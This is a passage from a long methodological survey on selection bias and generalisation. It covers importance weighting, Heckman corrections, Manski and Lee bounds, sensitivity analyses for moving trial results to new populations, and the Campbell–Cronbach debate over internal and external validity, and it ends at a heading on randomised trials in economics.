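Suppose an analyst wants a prediction rule f that does well in the target population. A loss function, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how bad it is to predict f(x) when the outcome is y, and the target risk is the average loss in the target population. Multiplying and dividing by P(x|S=1) gives

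target risk = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) × P(x) × P(y|x)

= Σ ℓ(f(x), y) × w(x) × P(x|S=1) × P(y|x), where w(x) = P(x) / P(x|S=1)

The second line is an average over the sample, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x). The analyst can therefore estimate the target risk, and choose the f that minimises it, without observing any outcomes outside the sample. Bayes' rule gives w(x) = P(S=1)/P(S=1|x), so the importance weight is Horvitz and Thompson's weight times a constant.

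In *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) explain that the analyst needs x and y for the sample but only x for the target population, which is often easy to get. If some kind of case occurs in the target population but never in the sample, the ratio of its frequency in the target population to its frequency in the sample is infinite, and in general nothing can be done. Even when the ratio is finite, the analyst usually has to estimate it, which is hard if x contains many variables.

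### When the weights help

Hidetoshi Shimodaira, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), showed that the best weights depend on the sample size and on whether the model is correct. Equal weights are best if the model is correct. If it is misspecified, so that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship, the density ratio w(x) is the best weight in large samples, and the best choice in moderate samples lies between the two. Shimodaira identified the weighted method as pseudo-maximum likelihood, which survey statisticians already used.

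Suppose an outcome equals x² and an analyst fits a straight line. If nearly all the sample is at x = 0 and x = 1, the unweighted line is close to y = x, which predicts 2 at x = 2, where the correct value is 4. If nearly all the target population is at x = 1 and x = 2, the best line for it is close to y = 3x − 2, which predicts 4 at x = 2. Weighting moves the fitted line from the first towards the second by counting the few sampled cases at x = 2 more heavily. An analyst who fitted a quadratic curve would recover the true relationship from either mix of cases, and weighting would only add noise.

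This suggests using a flexible model without weights. Feng and Tian cite a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that supports plain maximum likelihood when the model is well specified. But Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that very flexible models give very variable estimates, so the analyst still has to choose how flexible to be. Analysts usually choose by cross-validation, which scores a model on portions of the sample held back from fitting. Under covariate shift, those scores reflect performance on the sample's mix of cases, so they need weighting too.

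In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller report an experiment that indicates how much this can matter. They fitted a straight line to a curve using 150 cases with x mostly near 1, then tested it on cases with x near 2. The average test error was 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation to decide how strongly to weight the cases, and 0.077 when they used weighted cross-validation. The best achievable was 0.069. The straight line was wrong by design, so the experiment shows how much weighting can help a bad model but doesn't measure how often analysts have to use one.

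### The cost in variance

Suppose x is either 0 or 1. In the sample, 90% of cases have x = 0, but only 10% of the target population does. The weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for cases with x = 0 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for cases with x = 1. In a sample of 1,000, the 900 cases with x = 0 have a total weight of 100, and the 100 cases with x = 1 have a total weight of 900.

A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision is

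(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123

The approximation assumes that outcomes vary equally in the two groups. The 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 123 equally weighted ones, so the margin of error is nearly three times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 had equal weight. Averaging each group separately and then combining the averages would not narrow the margin, because nine tenths of the answer would still depend on 100 people. The other 900 can contribute more only if the researcher assumes something about how the two groups are related.

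One compromise, which Sugiyama and colleagues discuss, is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1:

| Power | Weights for x = 0 and x = 1 | Share of total weight on x = 1 | Equivalent number of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 and 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 and 3 | 50% | 360 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 1/9 and 9 | 90% | 123 |

In the target population, 90% of cases have x = 1, so only full weighting removes the bias. Raising the weights to the power 0.5 makes the estimate more precise but leaves half of the mismatch.

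### Can anyone check the assumption?

The main objection to ignorability is that it cannot be tested using the sample alone. In the survey of the training course, 60 of 100 people with the same x replied, and 45 of those had jobs. Under ignorability, the same 75% of the 40 people who did not reply would have jobs, which is 30 people. In fact only 5 did. The 60 replies are the same in both cases, so no test on them can distinguish the two.

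A few outcomes from the missing cases would help a lot in checking this assumption. If the researchers tracked down 20 of the 40 people who did not respond, they would expect about 15 to have jobs under ignorability, but would find only two or three. In many applications, though, nobody can collect such outcomes. For example, a bank does not learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

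Defenders of the assumption reply that better measurement makes it more plausible. Van Buuren describes a scale that wears out over time and fails to give some readings, in a study where the heavier objects happen to be weighed later. If nobody noted when each object was weighed, the readings are not missing at random. A researcher who recorded the time could compare objects weighed at about the same time, and might reasonably treat the remaining missing readings as random. The same defence works for the Head Start example, because the analyst had a record of family income. It is much weaker when people select themselves for reasons they don't report.

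The detailed records that make ignorability believable can also leave the analyst with very little usable information. The better x predicts who enters the data, the closer some of the selection probabilities get to zero and the larger the weights become. A person with a 1% chance of entering has to represent 100 people.

The machine learning researchers Laforgue and Clémençon think the covariate shift assumption fails in many practical situations, and that no method can come with statistical guarantees unless the analyst knows something about how the sample became biased. But they say analysts often do know something about this, such as which images are easier to collect or what kinds of people answer questionnaires.

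### Weighting when selection depends on something unmeasured

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. In simulated data, the outcome was a wavy function of x plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Whether a case entered the data depended on x, on a variable z that had no direct effect on the outcome, and on an unmeasured error. In the hardest version, that error had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome's error. About half of the 2,000 cases entered the data.

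Howe trained neural networks on the selected cases and had them produce 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The weighted networks did not have to estimate anything about selection, since Howe gave them the true probability of entry for each x and z. These are the results for values of x where at most 30% of cases entered:

| Method | Intervals that contained the outcome | Bias of the prediction |
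| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the true probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman's two-step method | 88.9% | 0.002 |

Weighting made the bias worse, and the table of λ in the previous section helps to explain why. A case with a 95% chance of entering the sample can get in with almost any unmeasured error, so its expected error in the outcome is only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.05. A case with a 5% chance gets in only if its unmeasured error is unusually high, so its expected error in the outcome is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.06 = 0.93. Weighting counts the second case 19 times as heavily as the first. The probabilities were correct given x and z, but removing the bias would have required probabilities that also depended on the outcome, like those in the calculation with 90% and 30% response rates.

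When the two errors were unrelated, so that ignorability held, the uncorrected networks were well calibrated. Howe notes that weighting is consistent in that case and simpler than Heckman's method.

The success of the two-step method depended on z. When Howe removed z's influence on selection, the method's intervals contained the outcome only 40.3% of the time, and its bias rose to 0.778. A maximum likelihood version reached 84.7% despite a bias of 0.582, because its intervals were wide enough to contain the outcome even when the prediction was poor.

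The simulation favours Heckman's method, because Howe generated the data from the model that the method assumes, with normal errors and a valid exclusion restriction. A correlation of 0.9 is also extreme, and at 0.6 the uncorrected intervals contained the outcome 77.8% of the time. Howe ran a harder test on real data about Californian house prices and wine quality, again choosing which cases to hide. In the regions with few selected cases, the two-step method had the smallest calibration error of any method that used only the selected outcomes. On the wine data, even networks trained on all the cases gave intervals that were too narrow.

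Howe also tried the correction on published tables of machine learning results, where researchers choose which benchmarks to report. Howe had no variable that affected reporting but not performance. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between the errors went to its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it.

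## Bounding the answer when selection is unknown

Selection models and weights both produce a single estimate from a biased sample, but they rely on an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the sample. Charles Manski proposed that researchers first report what the data show without any assumption about selection, which is usually a range, and then add assumptions one at a time to see how far each one narrows it. Economists call this partial identification because the data and assumptions narrow down the unknown quantity without determining its exact value.

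### The range without assumptions

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, started from the law of total probability, which splits an average into a part from the cases with recorded outcomes and a part from the cases without them:

E(y|x) = E(y|x, S=1) × P(S=1|x) + E(y|x, S=0) × P(S=0|x)

If the researcher drew a random sample and knows whose outcomes are missing, the data give every term except E(y|x, S=0), the average outcome among the missing cases. Suppose y cannot be below L or above H. The missing average must then lie between L and H, and substituting each extreme gives the bounds:

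lower bound = E(y|x, S=1) × P(S=1|x) + L × P(S=0|x)

upper bound = E(y|x, S=1) × P(S=1|x) + H × P(S=0|x)

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is (H − L) × P(S=0|x). For a yes-or-no outcome, H − L is 1, so the gap equals the share of cases that are missing.

Suppose a survey reaches 70% of the people who took a training course, and 60% of those it reaches have jobs. These employed respondents make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of everyone who took the course. If none of the people the survey missed have jobs, the overall employment rate is 42%, and if all of them do, it is 72%. Surveying a million people instead of a thousand would estimate these bounds more precisely, but they would still be 30 points apart.

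Manski's own example came from a study of homelessness by Irving Piliavin and Michael Sosin. They interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later.

| | Interviewed | Found again | Had a home | Rate among those found | Range for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 106 | 64 | 21 | 33% | 20% to 59% |
| Women | 31 | 14 | 3 | 21% | 10% to 65% |

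Each range rules out many possible rates, but together they do not show whether men or women were more likely to find a home. Men's rate could be up to 50 percentage points higher than women's or up to 45 points lower. Sampling error adds substantially to this uncertainty because the sample is so small.

The method has trouble with averages of outcomes that have no natural limit, such as wages, because a few missing people with enormous wages could raise the average to any level. The researcher can still bound the share of people who earn less than a given amount, because whether each person does is a yes-or-no outcome. Bounds on these shares can then be used to bound the median. With 70% of wages observed, the population median must lie between about the 29th and 71st percentiles of the observed wages. With fewer than half observed, as in Heckman's sample of married women, the data alone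 put no limits on the median.

Manski also suggested using the bounds to check selection models. If a model with normal errors implied that 75% of the people who took the course had jobs, something would be wrong with the model, because the data allow at most 72%.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

A researcher might assume that people who replied to the survey are at least as likely to have jobs as people who did not. The employment rate among those who did not reply is then at most 60%, and so is the overall rate. This is a monotonicity assumption because it specifies the direction of selection but not its size. It is weaker than ignorability, but it can still be wrong because the direction of selection can change over time, as it apparently did among working women.

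An instrument, meaning a variable that satisfies the exclusion restriction, can also narrow the range. Suppose the researchers had sent two letters at random. One asked for success stories, and the other offered help with finding work. Both got replies from 70% of people, but the people who replied were different:

- Of every 100 people who got the first letter, 50 replied that they had jobs, so the rate is between 50% and 80%.
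- Of every 100 people who got the second, 34 replied that they had jobs, so the rate is between 34% and 64%.

Because the letters were assigned at random, the true rate is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. It must therefore lie where the two ranges overlap, between 50% and 64%. If the ranges had not overlapped, the researchers would have learned that the instrument was invalid.

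| Assumption | Possible share with jobs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42% to 72% |
| People who replied are at least as likely to have jobs | 42% to 60% |
| The letters are a valid instrument | 50% to 64% |
| Both of the above | 50% to 60% |
| People who did not reply have jobs equally often | 60% |

Good instruments are scarce, so in 2000 Manski and John Pepper proposed a weaker version, the monotone instrumental variable. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* explains that it replaces the equality with an inequality. For example, a researcher who is unwilling to assume that graduates and non-graduates have the same employment rate may still assume that the graduates' rate is at least as high. If the data put the rate between 40% and 70% for non-graduates and between 35% and 60% for graduates, this assumption lowers the non-graduates' upper bound to 60% and raises the graduates' lower bound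 to 40%.

### Bounds on the effect of a treatment

In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Manski (1990) applied the approach to causal effects, where each person's outcome under the treatment they did not receive is missing. Suppose half of a population takes a course, and 60% of those who take it find work, compared with 40% of those who do not. If everyone took the course, between 30% and 80% would find work. If nobody did, between 20% and 70% would. The effect is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points.

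For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. So without assumptions about who takes the treatment, observational data cannot show whether it helps or harms.

Randomisation solves that problem, but outcomes can still go missing afterwards. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied this in a trial of Job Corps, an American programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 about eight months of residential education and job training. The trial showed that access eventually raised earnings, and Lee wanted to know whether it raised hourly wages or only led more people to work. Wages could be observed only for people with jobs, and the programme itself affected who had one. Lee saw no credible exclusion restriction, since every recorded characteristic that predicted employment could also affect wages.

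Joel Horowitz and Manski had extended the worst-case method to trials with missing data. Lee applied it to wages four years after randomisation, replacing missing wages with $2.46 or $15.96 an hour, near the bottom and top of the observed range. The estimated effect on log wages lay between −0.75 and 0.80, so the programme might have halved wages or more than doubled them.

Lee got a much narrower range by adding one monotonicity assumption: access to Job Corps may have led some people to work who otherwise would not have, but it did not stop anyone from working who otherwise would have. The procedure, now known as Lee bounds, then has four steps:

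1. Compare employment. About 61% of the programme group had jobs, compared with 57% of the control group.
2. Calculate the excess. The difference, divided by the programme group's employment rate, is about 6.8% using unrounded figures. This is the share of the programme group's workers who had jobs only because of the programme. The rest would have worked anyway and are comparable to the workers in the control group.
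3. Assume that the extra workers were the lowest paid. Removing the bottom 6.8% of wages from the programme group and comparing the remaining average with the control group's gives the upper bound, 0.093.
4. Assume instead that they were the highest paid. Removing the top 6.8% gives the lower bound, −0.019.

The effect on wages was therefore between about −2% and +9%, a range one fourteenth as wide as the worst-case one. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −3.7% and +11.2%.

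This range includes zero, but Lee argued that it is still evidence against the training being useless. People in the programme group lost work experience while they trained, which Lee estimated would have lowered their wages by about 5.8% if they had learned nothing of value. The trimmed range excludes a loss that large, but the worst-case range does not.

Lee bounds apply to the programme's effect on wages only for people who would have worked with or without it, not for people it drew into work. Their width depends mainly on the difference in employment rates between the treatment and control groups, not on how many wages are missing. At week 90, about 54% of wages were missing, but the two groups had almost equal employment rates, so the estimated bounds on the wage effect were narrow, at 4.2% and 4.3%.

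A range this narrow relies heavily on monotonicity. Equal employment rates could also occur if the programme moved some people into work and an equal number out of it, for example by encouraging the second group to continue their education. The workers in the treatment and control groups would then be different kinds of people, and the range could miss the true effect. Lee notes that researchers can partly check for this by comparing the workers' background characteristics across the two groups.

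### When the range is too wide to use

Critics usually complain that bounds don't help anyone decide what to do. Lee's worst-case range, for example, was almost as consistent with a very harmful programme as with a very beneficial one. Winship and Mare concluded that results are likely to stay ambiguous where selection is a problem.

Manski replies that the width shows how much of a narrower estimate's precision comes from assumptions. If the data alone are consistent with anything from 42% to 72%, a researcher who reports 60% with a small margin of error got most of that precision from an assumption. The textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation* sums up Manski's view as a preference for a credible range over "precisely estimated nonsense". Manski also expected researchers to keep disagreeing about selection because they differ in what they are willing to assume.

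Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. If the training course is worth funding when at least 40% of participants have jobs, a range of 42% to 72% is enough to justify funding it. If the threshold is 50%, the range extends to both sides of it, and the official needs either another assumption or a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The worst case is also often hard to believe, since few people would expect everyone who didn't answer a survey to be without a job.

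### How large a violation would overturn the finding?

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming that selection causes no bias and allowing for the worst possible bias. The researcher asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the survey, the overall rate is 0.42 + 0.3r, where r is the rate among people who did not reply. This overall rate falls below 50% only if r is below about 27%, compared with 60% among those who replied. The reader can then judge whether such a large gap is plausible.

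Several 2026 papers apply this reasoning to moving trial results to a new population. Reweighting a trial relies on the standard assumption that people with the same measured characteristics respond alike in both populations.

Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, consider an unmeasured characteristic U that changes how well a treatment works. If its influence on the effect is linear and equally strong for everyone, then

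true effect in the target population = reweighted estimate + β × Δ

where β is how much the effect changes per unit of U, and Δ is how much the average of U differs between the target population and the trial after adjustment for what was measured. In the earlier example of the test-score treatment, the reweighted estimate was 7.6 points and the treatment was worth buying at 5 points or more. The decision would change only if β × Δ were below −2.6. If patients who follow instructions gain 6 points more than those who do not, the share who follow them would have to be at least 43 percentage points lower in the region than in the trial.

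Because β and Δ depend on the units of U, the paper also expresses the result in terms of two shares. One is the share of the remaining variation in treatment effects that U explains, and the other is the share of the remaining variation in trial participation that it explains. If the imbalance is also the same for everyone, U can cause a bias of size B only if

product of the two shares ≥ V × (B/σ)²

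Here V is the variance in participation and σ is the standard deviation of the treatment effects, both left unexplained by the measured characteristics. With V = 0.2, B = 2.6 and σ = 5, the product must be at least 0.054, so U would have to explain about 23% of each. Researchers can compare this threshold with the same product for a measured characteristic, such as age.

The method's weak point is that the analyst has to assume a value for σ or bound it, because σ depends on both potential outcomes of each person. The paper tests the method only on simulated and partly simulated data. In a simulation where the strength of U's influence varied between people, the intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, even when the assumed strength was as high as 1.

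*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit on outcomes instead. Among people with the same measured characteristics and the same treatment, each outcome may be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the target population as in the trial. Setting Λ = 1 gives the standard assumption that each outcome is equally common in both. For any larger value, the method finds the highest possible average outcome by shifting as much probability as the limit allows from low outcomes to high ones, and finds the lowest by doing the reverse. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that the same data and assumptions cannot justify a narrower range.

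Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60% in a trial. With Λ = 1.25, failures among treated people may be 1.25 times as common in the target population, which would lower their recovery rate to 50%. Recoveries among untreated people may also be 1.25 times as common, which would raise their recovery rate to 50%. The effect could then be zero, so 1.25 is the tipping point at which the finding no longer holds.

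The paper's simulations included an unmeasured characteristic that made the standard assumption false. In one comparison, the sharp bounds with Λ = 2 always contained the true effect and were 2.76 units wide, while worst-case bounds were 14.6 units wide. Ordinary confidence intervals contained the true effect about half the time with 200 participants but less than a tenth of the time with 5,000, because they narrowed around the wrong value as the trial grew. The paper does not apply the method to a real trial, and the bounds do not yet allow for sampling error. The analyst also cannot determine from the data which Λ is right.

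### Few sites and many differences between them

Besides the unmeasured traits of individuals, places differ in their institutions, prices and policies, which can also change an experiment's result. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study the case where researchers have measured these differences between places but have run too few experiments to separate their effects.

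Suppose a lending programme raises household revenue by 1.2 units more in one country than in another, and the first country has both larger loans and more promotion. The two experiments give the combined influence of these differences but not the influence of each, so a researcher cannot predict the effect in a third country with larger loans and ordinary promotion. If the researcher assumes that neither difference can change the effect by more than 1 unit, each must contribute between 0.2 and 1.

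The paper applies this method to seven experiments on microcredit, small loans to poor households, each in a different country. It hides the results from one country and predicts them from the other six. Six countries give only five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for interest rates, loan size, promotion and their combinations. The analysis therefore adds three restrictions in turn:

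- No term can have an influence larger than one standard deviation of revenue.
- Higher interest rates cannot make access to credit more beneficial, at least for a typical programme.
- No squared or combined term can matter more than any of the three basic terms.

For Bosnia, the first two restrictions left a range about 4,390 revenue units wide, which included zero. The third narrowed it to between 37 and 127, which contained the hidden experiment's estimate of 80. For Morocco, the range after all three restrictions was still −1,653 to 4,763, and the hidden estimate was 81.

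The Bosnian result is fragile. Allowing for sampling error, the range ran from −1,070 to 1,407. Boyarsky and colleagues also repeated the estimation with the data split in seven ways, and in four of them no set of coefficients satisfied both the data and the restrictions. Removing any one of the six countries brought zero back into the range. So did a milder version of the third restriction, which compared each combined term only with its own components. Almost all the precision came from one strong assumption, as the stepwise presentation shows.

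### When a causal diagram leaves the answer open

Researchers can also state their assumptions in a selection diagram, which marks where two populations may differ. Complete algorithms can check whether the diagram and the available data uniquely determine the effect in the new population. If they don't, researchers can use partial transportability methods to look for the highest and lowest values of the effect among all the models that fit the diagram and the data.

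Suppose a training course helps people find work only by helping them earn a certificate. In the city that ran the trial, 80% of people with certificates found jobs, compared with 30% of people without them. Under the assumed diagram, the pass rate may differ in a second city, but employers there treat certificates the same way and nothing unmeasured affects both passing and being hired. If q is the unknown pass rate in the second city, the share of participants who find jobs is 0.3 + 0.5q. That share must lie between 30% and 80%, or between 55% and 80% if the researcher learns that at least half of participants pass.

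The same approach can bound how often a prediction rule will be wrong in a new setting. If a rule makes mistakes for 5% of people with certificates and 20% of people without them, and only the pass rate can change, its overall error rate in the second city cannot exceed 20%. In 2024 Kasra Jalaldoust, Alexis Bellot and Elias Bareinboim developed a general method for such problems. It uses neural networks to search for the highest error rate consistent with the diagram and the data from earlier settings.

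## Whether a study should first be right about its own subjects

The methods described so far correct, reweight or bound a result after the data are collected. Psychologists and educational researchers more often ran their own experiments, so they could ask how to design a study whose result would also hold elsewhere. A design that reduces one kind of error often increases another, and these researchers have argued since the 1950s about which error to address first.

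### Campbell's case for internal validity

Donald Campbell introduced the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" in 1957 because of two worries about the research of the time. According to Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, he thought that field researchers drew poor conclusions about cause and effect (a lack of internal validity) and doubted that laboratory results would hold outside the laboratory (a possible lack of external validity). In the 1957 article, Campbell called internal validity "the prior and indispensable consideration".

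Campbell and Stanley explained in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963, published as a book in 1966) that nobody can interpret an experiment that lacks internal validity, because the treatment may have had nothing to do with the result. Suppose schools that buy a reading programme get better scores only because they are richer. A researcher who then finds the advantage in cities but not in villages has learned something about where rich schools are but nothing about the programme.

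Campbell and Stanley also thought that random assignment and probability theory could deal with internal validity, but that the question of external validity was "never completely answerable". Their reason was David Hume's point that no logic fully justifies generalising from observed cases to unobserved ones. Strictly, an experiment shows an effect only under the conditions its groups shared, including the pupils' ages, the region, the year and even the barometric pressure. Researchers generalise by guessing which conditions matter. They don't expect the earth's magnetic field to affect a teaching method, for example, though it might well affect an experiment on iron bars.

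Guesses about whether a result generalizes rely on what Campbell and Stanley called the "stickiness" of nature, the assumption that events close together in time, space and other respects tend to follow the same laws. They advised making an experiment as similar as possible to the setting where people will use the result, without giving up internal validity.

### Threats to generalising an experiment

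Campbell and Stanley listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. The four are:

- Pretesting. A test before the treatment can change how people respond to it. Their example is an audience that watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, straight after a 100-item test of attitudes to Jews. Some viewers who would otherwise have enjoyed the love story and missed the message may now notice it.
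- Selection. Nine school systems turn a researcher down and a tenth agrees. As Campbell and Stanley point out, the staff of the tenth almost certainly have higher morale and less fear of inspection, and the new method may work only in schools like theirs.
- Reactive arrangements. People who know they are in an experiment try to work out what the experimenter wants. Pupils whom a strange teacher takes to a separate room will wonder why.
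- Multiple treatments. If the same pupils try several teaching methods in turn, the earlier lessons do not wear off. The last method may work differently for pupils who have had no other.

These conditions are a problem only if they change the treatment's effect. If high morale raises scores equally in treated and untreated classes, it cancels out when the classes are compared.

In 1949, Richard Solomon proposed a design that can measure the influence of a pretest. The experimenter randomly assigns people to four groups, which get both the pretest and the treatment, only the pretest, only the treatment, or neither. Suppose the film raises tolerance scores by 10 points among people who took the pretest and by 4 points among the rest. The pretest added 6 points to the film's effect, and 4 points is the better forecast for an ordinary cinema, where audiences take no pretest.

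There was little evidence that pretests exaggerate effects. Campbell and Stanley found that the few published studies showed that pretests either had no influence on a treatment's effect or weakened it, as in Solomon's work, where a pretest made spelling training less effective. Whether a pretest's influence matters also depends on the target population. Schoolchildren take tests often, so a result for tested pupils may be what a school needs.

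Their model of good practice was a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page. Teachers rolled a die to decide which pupils would get written comments on a test, then used the next scheduled test to measure the effect. The comments raised scores in a study of 74 teachers in 12 school systems, and as far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew about the experiment. Few teaching methods can be tested this way, since teachers mostly address a whole class at once.

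### From two kinds of validity to four

In 1968 Glenn Bracht and Gene Glass divided external validity into population validity (which people a result holds for) and ecological validity (which conditions it holds under), and made a longer list of threats. Course notes from the University of Connecticut illustrate two of them. A teaching method may look better than its rival on an essay test but no different on a multiple-choice test, and a treatment that takes weeks to work will look useless if the researcher measures the outcome on the last day. Bernstein, Bohrnstedt and Borgatta (1975), in *External Validity and Evaluation Research*, drew up a similar list for evaluations of social programmes.

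In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell split each of the original types in two. They divided internal validity into statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the supposed cause and effect are related, and a narrower internal validity, which concerns whether that relation is causal. They divided external validity into construct validity, which concerns what to call the cause and the effect, and a narrower external validity, which concerns the people and places the finding holds for.

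Field experience had shown that naming the cause was harder than it looked, because staff often deliver a different treatment from the one in the research plan. Members of the control group can also distort the comparison if they lose heart when they learn that others are getting something better, or try harder to prove themselves. Administrators may compensate them with other resources, and some control group members will copy the treatment. If treated pupils gain 5 points and discouraged controls lose 3, the trial shows a difference of 8 points, 3 of which come from disappointment.

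*A Revision of the Campbellian Validity System* (2020) describes a hypothetical trial of a therapy for young offenders, all of whom also attend an ordinary programme. Scores for conflict with other people fall by 35 points in the group that gets therapy, by 15 in a group that gets general attention instead, and by 5 in a group that gets only the ordinary programme. The therapy sessions therefore lower scores by 30 points more than the ordinary programme alone. Attention accounts for 10 of those points, so a researcher can attribute only 20 to the therapy's specific content.

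Many readers assumed that internal validity included getting such labels right. Campbell tried to correct them in 1986 by renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". "Local" means that it concerns only the people, place and time of the study, and "molar" means that it concerns the whole treatment package, not the specific part that caused the effect. He renamed external validity "proximal similarity" because he thought researchers should generalise to cases that visibly resemble the ones they studied. The Research Methods Knowledge Base, an online textbook, reports that Campbell doubted the second name would catch on, and in the end neither name did.

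In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) kept the four types of validity but extended construct validity to the labels for people and settings. In one of their examples, an experiment in a Montreal hospital, nurses gave patients awaiting surgery a tour and a short course about what to expect.

| Type of validity | Question about the hospital course |
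| --- | --- |
| Statistical conclusion | Did recovery differ between patients who took the course and those who did not, and by how much? |
| Internal | Did the course cause the difference? |
| Construct | Was the cause "patient education" in general, or only the information and not the tour? |
| External | Would a similar course help patients in other hospitals, or patients having other operations? |

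Random sampling would help with the last question, but Shadish and colleagues concede that it is rarely feasible. Researchers sometimes sample people at random, but hardly ever treatments, outcome measures or settings. Instead, they usually choose cases that are deliberately varied, or typical of the ones that matter, although no statistical theory guarantees that this will work.

### Cronbach's objection

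Shadish and colleagues took part of their account of generalisation from the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach, who was also the best-known critic of Campbell's priorities. Cronbach (1982) described a study by its units (usually people), treatments, observations and settings, and used the initials to keep three things apart:

- utos: the particular people, treatments, measurements and places in the study
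- UTOS: the wider classes that the researcher meant them to represent
- \*UTOS (read "star-UTOS"): people, treatments, measurements and places that differ from anything in the study.

Suppose researchers evaluated a preschool programme in Memphis in the 1980s by testing the reading of poor African American children. These children and their tests belong to utos. Poor African American children in such programmes in general would be part of UTOS. An official in Dallas who wants to know whether a somewhat different programme would improve poor Hispanic children's mathematics next year is asking about \*UTOS.

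Cronbach held that policy makers nearly always ask questions of the Dallas kind, because a programme they adopt will run at a later date, with other staff and usually with other people. Establishing internal validity in Campbell's sense does not answer these questions, and Cronbach dismissed it as "trivial, past-tense, and local". He also thought scientists demand more certainty about causes than many policy makers do. An official may prefer a provisional finding to a secure one about a single place, if the provisional finding comes with some indication of how widely it applies.

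Some of the quarrel was about words. Cronbach used "internal validity" for the step from utos to UTOS, which Campbell counted as external validity. But a real disagreement remains, and some arithmetic helps to locate it. Leaving chance aside, the error that an official makes by relying on a study has two parts:

estimate − effect in the target population = (estimate − effect among the study's subjects) + (effect among the study's subjects − effect in the target population)

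Campbell wanted researchers to remove the error about a study's own subjects before they worried about the error from applying its result elsewhere. An official deciding for a region cares only about the total error. Suppose a teaching method would raise scores by 4 points in the official's region. A randomised trial elsewhere correctly finds a gain of 7 points for its own pupils. A flawed comparison within the region finds 5, because the keener schools adopted the method first. The flawed comparison misses the regional effect by 1 point, while the trial misses it by 3 despite being right about its own pupils.

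Campbell's side can reply that the official does not know either error in advance. The local comparison might just as easily have been off by 10 points. Randomisation removes the first part of the error, except for chance, but no equally dependable procedure removes the second. So much depends on how large the two errors usually are. Researchers can investigate this by running the same trial at many sites or by checking non-randomised studies against trials.

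The choice also comes up when researchers decide when to randomise. If they wait until volunteers have agreed to accept either treatment, fewer people drop out because they dislike their assignment, but the trial includes only people willing to accept either one. Cook and Shadish report that in 1988 James Heckman and Joseph Hotz questioned whether policy makers should care about such people, since believing in a treatment may be part of what makes it work.

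Other critics doubt that researchers can settle internal validity first. Hammersley (1991), in *A note on Campbell's distinction between internal and external validity*, argues that nobody can discover a causal relationship without considering whether it applies to other cases. Persson, a philosopher at Lund University, gives experimental artefacts as one reason to doubt the order. To recognise that a result comes from the peculiarities of the apparatus, a researcher needs some idea of what would happen without it.

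This criticism is strongest when a researcher wants to identify the cause. It is weaker against the modest claim that Campbell's 1986 label describes. A trial can show that something in a treatment package made a difference to the people in the trial, even if nobody knows what it was or whether it would do so again.

### Experiments that are not meant to generalise

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended laboratory studies against critics, who often dismissed them because the participants were unrepresentative or the setting was artificial. He argued that many experimenters never meant to predict what happens in ordinary life. Some test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and others want to know whether something can happen at all.

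One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth, and the infants clung to the cloth one even when the wire one supplied the milk. Wild monkeys never encounter such mothers, and Harlow's monkeys were not a random sample of any population. The experiment still counted against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them, because that theory predicted the opposite result in Harlow's laboratory.

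Artificial conditions can even strengthen a finding. If people obey an experimenter who has no real power over them, it is reasonable to suspect they would also obey someone who does.

In consumer research, Calder, Phillips and Tybout's *Beyond External Validity* (1983) similarly argued that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory. Campbell and Stanley had already accepted much of this. They called an "ivory-tower" laboratory science valuable even when it is unrepresentative, and noted that physics and chemistry had succeeded without worrying about representativeness. They asked for more representativeness in research on teaching because teachers would use the results.

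Mook's defence depends on the experimenter keeping to the limited claim. Showing that an effect can occur doesn't establish how often it occurs or how large it usually is, so it cannot justify changing practice in a school or court. If the theory is supposed to explain behaviour outside the laboratory, someone will eventually have to test it there.

### Randomised trials in economics

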